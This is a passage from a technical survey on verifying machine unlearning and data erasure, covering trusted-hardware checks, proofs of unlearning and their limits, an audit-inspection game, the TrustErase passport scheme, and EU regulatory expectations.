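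A provider can also run only part of the work on protected hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) does this for training that adds noise to limit each person's influence on the model. A protected processor holds the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary graphics processor, and recomputes a random sample of the results. As with replaying a training record, a small sample is enough to expose widespread cheating. The check presumably must tolerate rounding differences.

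### What a valid proof covers

A valid proof shows that the provider ran the agreed functions on the records behind the published fingerprints, that the deleted record's fingerprint isn't among them, and that this produced the model whose fingerprint was published. Nguyen and colleagues call this correctness and distinguish it from completeness, meaning that the data's influence is gone.

A proof that a record's fingerprint is absent from the training set doesn't show that its content is absent, because a lightly edited copy has a different fingerprint. Duplicates cause the same problem for training records. In Eisenhofer's protocol, even an exact copy can stay in the training set, because the protocol attaches the contributor's identity to each record and the same photograph from two people therefore has two fingerprints. If one of them asks for deletion, the proof is valid even though the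 model still trains on the other copy.

Data outside the commitment can also matter. A chain of proofs that starts from an existing language model covers only the data that the provider adds, as a training record would. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest proving only the unlearning when users trust the initial training, which saves time but leaves the initial training unproven.

The agreed procedure may also remove too little. Eisenhofer's protocol accepts any unlearning function that both sides agree on, and in the experiments the approximate functions were the fastest to prove. One of them subtracts the updates that the forgotten record caused during training. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. The forgotten record moves it to 1, and the next record moves it halfway to 2, leaving it at 1.5. Subtracting the forgotten record's update gives 0.5, but retraining without that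 record would move the weight halfway from 0 to 2, leaving it at 1. The proof would still be valid, and the record would count as deleted.

Finally, the provider can prove all this about one model and answer users with another. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem to verifiable inference, which proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Maheri and colleagues report that proving a single prediction usually takes more computation than their two-hour proof, so a provider couldn't do it for every answer. Protected hardware may solve the problem with less computation if the attested program checks the fingerprint of the weights it loads.

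### How many inspections an auditor should make

Regulators have to inspect providers that don't supply proofs, and inspections cost money. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) modelled inspection as a game between an auditor and a provider. They cite Everalbum, a photo-app company, and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, as firms that kept personal data after people asked for its deletion.

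The provider chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by the ε of certified unlearning. A smaller ε means a model closer to a retrained one. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, and this accuracy loss grows with the square of the share of data that people want removed. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m, which cost c each. If the provider fails any inspection, it pays a fine p and must unlearn properly. The auditor wants revenue from fines, low costs and a small ε. The analysis assumes that the auditor knows how much accuracy the provider would lose by complying.

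The probability of detection is

1 − ξᵐ · e^(−mε)

where ξ is 1 minus δ and the false-alarm rate. Lin and colleagues set ξ to 1 in their main analysis, and the best number of inspections for a given ε is then

m = (1/ε) · ln(pε/c)

They emphasise an "audit paradox", in which the auditor does best by inspecting less when fines are high and deletion requests are numerous. As requests increase, the provider unlearns less thoroughly to protect the model's accuracy, and poor unlearning is easier to detect. Raising the fine has less and less effect beyond a certain point. They see the same pattern in China, which has high fines and reduced its audits of personal-data handling in 2025, but a comparison of two regions can't establish the cause.

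The formula greatly overstates what an auditor can detect because it uses only one of the two inequalities through which a certificate limits a test's two error rates. The table uses a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per inspection. The last column applies both inequalities, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a negligible δ.

| ε | Best number of inspections in the model | Detection in the model | Most that any test could detect |
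|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% | 14% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 97.5% | 37% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 98% | 95% |

More inspections of the same model can't close the gap, because the limit also applies to all of them combined. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated across inspections of one model, and they leave this to later work. The paradox needs only the assumption that poor unlearning is easier to detect, which the last column supports. However, their estimates of how much to inspect are unreliable for small ε.

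The main analysis also sets ξ to 1, which rules out false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 20 independent inspections, fining providers after a single failure would penalize 64% of those that had removed everything.

Lin and colleagues also compare secret inspection plans with announced ones. The auditor always does better overall by announcing its plan, and in simulations with a small digit classifier, the provider did better too. They call this a win-win, but their game doesn't include the people who asked for deletion as players. If the auditor cares enough about revenue, it announces fewer inspections, the provider unlearns less thoroughly, and the auditor collects more in fines.

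### An authority that holds the key

*TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces statistical inspection with a trusted authority that holds secret matrices. Before training, the developer lists the classes that it may have to remove and gives each one a fixed random matrix C, called a passport. The changes to the model go into an adapter, the product B · C · A. Training adjusts A and B, which all the passports share, until each passport gives a model that fails on its own class and works on the others.

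When a request arrives, the provider releases the adapter with the matching passport. The provider splits C into two factors and multiplies one into B and the other into A, so outsiders can't read the passport from the released weights. The authority has the original A and B, so it can undo the multiplication to recover C. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, with B = 2, C = 3 and A = 5, the released product would be 30, and the authority would divide by 2 and by 5 to get 3. Honestly produced adapters gave relative errors of about 10⁻⁶, far below the tolerance of 0.01.

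On CIFAR-10, the resulting model got none of the forgotten class right and 96.8% of the other pictures, compared with 96.5% for a retrained model. But the check shows only that the provider released the right adapter. The developer trained A and B on every class, and anyone who holds them can insert a different passport and get the class back. The method therefore only suppresses the class, which may be enough for a provider that just wants to disable a capability. The developer must also choose the classes before training, and the method can't remove a single person's records. The experiments covered at most 100 classes.

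The scheme fails if the authority is dishonest or loses the secret matrices. Hendrix and colleagues leave a zero-knowledge version, which would let others verify the check, for later work. In Eisenhofer's protocol, any user can check the same proof as the auditor and expose an auditor who accepted a false one, so the auditor only saves users time. Lin's auditor needs no secret matrices but has a financial interest in finding violations.

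### What regulators ask for

Experts commissioned by the EDPB (2025) concluded that erasing someone's data from a model means deleting both the training data and their influence on the model. A provider that deletes its files and filters the model's answers does not meet that standard, because the data still influence the model.

Under the EDPB's non-binding recommendations, issued after its 2025 review of erasure practices, organisations should verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it, according to *Delete and Disclose*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, as the check of internal representations by Zhou and colleagues does. But a duty to demonstrate erasure doesn't determine which test counts, how many errors the test may make or whether a proof of procedure is enough. The French regulator accepts that retraining may cost too much,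 so it can't always expect a provider to show that its model matches a retrained one.

The deadline also limits the kind of evidence a provider can produce. The GDPR requires an organisation to act within one month, or three in complex cases, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Retraining a large language model can take months, and proving the retraining would take far longer. A provider could prove in time that it had edited the model, but the regulator would still need separate tests to find out whether the edit had removed the data's influence.

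Nguyen and colleagues also describe a shared log that several organisations keep, so that no single one can alter it. It would record each request, the chosen procedure and the model's fingerprints before and after the procedure. A regulator could use the log to see when the provider responded and what it said it did, but couldn't tell from the log alone whether the provider ran the procedure correctly.

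Erasure is even harder to demonstrate when one company trains a model and others adapt it or sell access to it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examines the legal, technical and operational obstacles in such supply chains. The company that receives a deletion request may not have the training data or the weights, in which case it can only pass on evidence from the company that does.
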